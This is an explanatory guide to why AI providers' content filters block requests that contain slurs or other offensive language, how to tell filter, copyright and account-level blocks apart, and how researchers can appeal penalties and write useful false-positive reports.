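In August 2025, a user in *Why are simple prompts flagged as violating policy?* got this error from GPT-5 for the single word "Hello", though other models worked. OpenAI's support staff explained that the API uses the same message for content that breaks a rule, for suspected misuse such as jailbreaks or attempts to copy a model's abilities, and for restrictions on an account. Somebody who gets the error after sending a Zulu slur therefore can't assume that the slur caused it. If sending "Hello" also fails, the account or the service is a more likely cause than the slur.

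On 29 July 2026, a fault in OpenAI's service caused more requests than usual to fail with the error code `invalid_prompt`. OpenAI resolved the problem 85 minutes after first announcing it (*Elevated error rates with the invalid_prompt error code*, 2026). A researcher who tested slurs during that time could easily have counted these errors as blocks.

A developer who checks every text with OpenAI's moderation tool can still get this error. In *Your prompt was flagged as potentially violating our usage policy*, a thread about the older o1 models, a user sent a failed prompt to the tool, which didn't flag it.

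Users who reported the problem got little help. In the GPT-5 thread, support asked for the time and request ID of a failed "Hello". Two users posted both, but support couldn't say when the problem would be fixed, and the request still failed for one of them six days later. Later in the thread, support asked for an organisation ID, though the posted logs already contained such IDs, and closed the case when nobody replied. Users in the o1 thread said they received standard replies and a message saying OpenAI had fixed an error when it hadn't. One got an account back after several weeks.

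These threads show that a detailed report isn't always enough, but not how often reports succeed, because people have less reason to post when support solves their problem quickly. The user who started *How to repot false flags of violating usage policy?* wanted a "dispute" button and some assurance that a person would review the case.

OpenAI offers a thumbs-down button for feedback on some responses, but using it doesn't immediately lift extra checks on an account. It tells customers to contact support if a clearly harmless request fails repeatedly. These instructions are for checks on biology and cybersecurity, and biologists and security professionals can apply for trusted access to reduce such interruptions. The instructions include no equivalent for people who study offensive language. For the ChatGPT website, OpenAI's *Why Was My ChatGPT Prompt Blocked?* also directs users to support.

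OpenAI's API can now return moderation scores with a reply, but as a post in *New feature* explains, these scores don't stop the model from processing the text. If an app hides a definition because of a high hate score, its developer made that decision and can change it, so complaints belong with the developer rather than OpenAI.

### Anthropic and the wrong suspect

People who study offensive language can easily misread Anthropic's "content filtering policy" error, which generally concerns the copying of existing works. Many slurs appear in song lyrics, novels and speeches. If someone asks Claude for the full lyrics of a song that contains a slur and gets this error, the long quotation is a more likely cause than the slur. Testing the same word in a new sentence would help show which one caused the error.

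Anthropic invites feedback from people who get the error when they weren't trying to copy anything. It also warns that it may suspend accounts that repeatedly try to obtain copyrighted text, so resubmitting the same lyrics is a bad way to test the filter.

Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* says that this older model's filters look for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A slur shouldn't trigger them, but encoded text might, because people sometimes use codes to hide dangerous requests. A developer who encodes offensive words to hide them could therefore cause a block that the plain words would not.

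Customers can report mistakes with this model to Anthropic's API support, switch to the earlier Sonnet 4 or, if they work in fields such as scientific research, ask about exemptions for vetted users. Anthropic's explanation of the filters doesn't mention exemptions for work on offensive language, though a lexicographer wouldn't need one if the filters are as narrow as Anthropic describes.

### Alibaba's short answers

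Qwen Cloud checks every request, and customers can't turn the check off. When it finds a problem, it returns the error code "data_inspection_failed". The error message may identify the input or the output as the cause, or indicate only that one of them contains inappropriate content. It includes no category or score, so a customer can't tell whether an insult or a political statement triggered the filter.

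Other codes are more useful. One indicates a match with a custom rule, and another indicates a suspected intellectual property violation. A customer who gets the custom-rule code should check the custom policy before blaming Alibaba's filter.

Developers have a little more control over speech recognition. Alibaba's Fun-ASR model uses a built-in list of sensitive words by default, and developers can set it to replace those words with asterisks or delete them. Asterisks are better for a transcript of a harassment case, because a deletion leaves no sign that anyone said anything. In another model that transcribes files, the word filter is always on.

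Qwen Cloud's moderation guide doesn't describe a way to dispute a block. Anyone who contacts Alibaba about one should include both the request ID and the text of the prompt. Qwen Cloud logs the ID and time of each request but normally doesn't keep the prompt after returning the response, so support might not be able to see the blocked words from the ID alone.

### Appealing an account penalty

Account reviews are based on patterns over many requests. Microsoft's system assesses how often a customer sends flagged text, how severe the text is, and whether the behaviour seems intentional.

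An AI model normally reviews the flagged texts first, and Microsoft employees may also review them if the model's result is too uncertain. If Microsoft confirms abuse, it emails the customer and usually gives them a chance to explain or fix the problem, except in severe or repeated cases. A lexicographer would probably find the chance to explain more useful than another automated check.

Some customers can apply to keep Microsoft's employees from reading their prompts. This might appeal to a researcher with confidential interviews, but it also removes the human reviewer who might recognise that a flagged prompt is a dictionary entry. Microsoft may still check prompts automatically, and if it detects severe or repeated abuse, it may ask the customer to allow human review again.

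OpenAI puts appeal links in its emails about warnings, suspensions and closures, and offers forms for people who can't find the email about a warning or closure. It says that discussing a sensitive topic does not by itself lead to permanent closure, which should reassure people who research slurs. However, it doesn't guarantee that a review will restore an account.

Developers can attach an identifier to each of their users, so that OpenAI can block one person instead of the whole organisation. OpenAI "cannot currently unblock an individual identifier", though it doesn't use these blocks for slurs at present.

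### What the providers promise

In their guides to blocked requests, none of the five providers promises that a person will review a disputed block or sets a deadline for an answer. Only Microsoft mentions human review, in its description of account monitoring, and only for some cases.

Providers also rarely give reasons for their decisions. OpenAI includes one in its account closure notices, and the rejection Bell received had a reason field, which Microsoft labels optional. The closest thing to a deadline is a moderator's reply to Cormack, which said that requests for access to models take about ten business days and that a support ticket wouldn't speed them up. That estimate may not apply to requests for modified filters.

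Microsoft and OpenAI both list the details to include in a false-positive report, but neither list includes the language of the text, and neither company offers a reviewer who can read it. The French developer got the usual advice to contact support through the Azure portal. If support staff can't read Tamil, they may have to rely on machine translation, which could turn a harmless sentence into an insult or hide a real insult.

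### Whether EU law gives a right to complain

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives users of online platforms at least six months to complain if a platform removes their content or suspends their account. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions on these complaints, so a platform can't leave them entirely to software. Users can also take a dispute to a certified outside body.

These rights probably don't cover a blocked API request. The Act defines an online platform as a service that stores information for its users and makes it available to the public. An API returns its reply only to the customer who asked for it.

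A wider group of companies, called hosting services, must give reasons when they restrict a user's content or account. Hosting means storing information at a user's request. A service that discards each prompt after processing it doesn't obviously fit this definition, but one with features that store conversations might.

People whose posts disappear from a public forum because of a classifier have a legal right to complain to the forum, unless its operator is small enough to be exempt. The complaint rules don't give the forum a similar right against the company that supplied the classifier.

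### Letting users adjust the filter

To avoid complaints, Chien, McKee and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Recourse for Reclamation* letting people who chat with a language model change the threshold of its toxicity filter themselves. They argue that a fixed threshold can keep people from using slurs that their own community has reclaimed. In a pilot study with 30 participants, the adjustable filter was easier to use than a fixed one. The study was too small to show how such a filter would work for different communities.

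Letting people loosen the filter makes most sense in a private conversation, where the person who changes the setting also reads the result. If an app publishes the text, that person's choice affects other readers too. A threshold also can't separate a proud use of a slur from a hostile one if the classifier gives both the same score.

Google and Microsoft now offer settings that only developers can change directly, but a developer could let an app's users choose between configurations. On Azure, the developer could create a standard configuration and a looser one that blocks only high-severity text, then apply the user's choice to each request. The developer would need Microsoft's approval to let users turn off the hate filter completely.

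### What a useful report contains

A report should let support staff find and repeat the failed request. In the vaccine thread, the volunteer recommended including the request ID, time, region, model version, exact prompt and complete filter results. The report should also include the filter settings, because a text that passes at one threshold may fail at another.

The example should be the shortest harmless text that still causes the block. The Hungarian user found such a text by deleting one letter at a time. A matched English text then shows whether the same content passes in English, and a second text in the original language, with only the suspicious word changed, helps to identify the cause. An invented report about a Spanish river might include these results:

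| Text | Meaning | Result in five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| El río Negro es largo. | The Negro River is long. | Blocked five times |
| El río Blanco es largo. | The Blanco River is long. | Passed five times |
| The Black River is long. | – | Passed five times |

If support staff saw only the first and last sentences, they might suspect a general problem with Spanish. The second sentence makes that unlikely because it differs from the first by only one word. The repeated attempts also make a temporary fault less likely.

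The report should also explain what the word means and why the sentence is harmless, in case nobody at the provider reads the language. OpenAI asks customers for a "brief, redacted description" of the task. Redacting passwords and private data is sensible, but if a customer also replaces the blocked word with asterisks, support staff can't reproduce the error.
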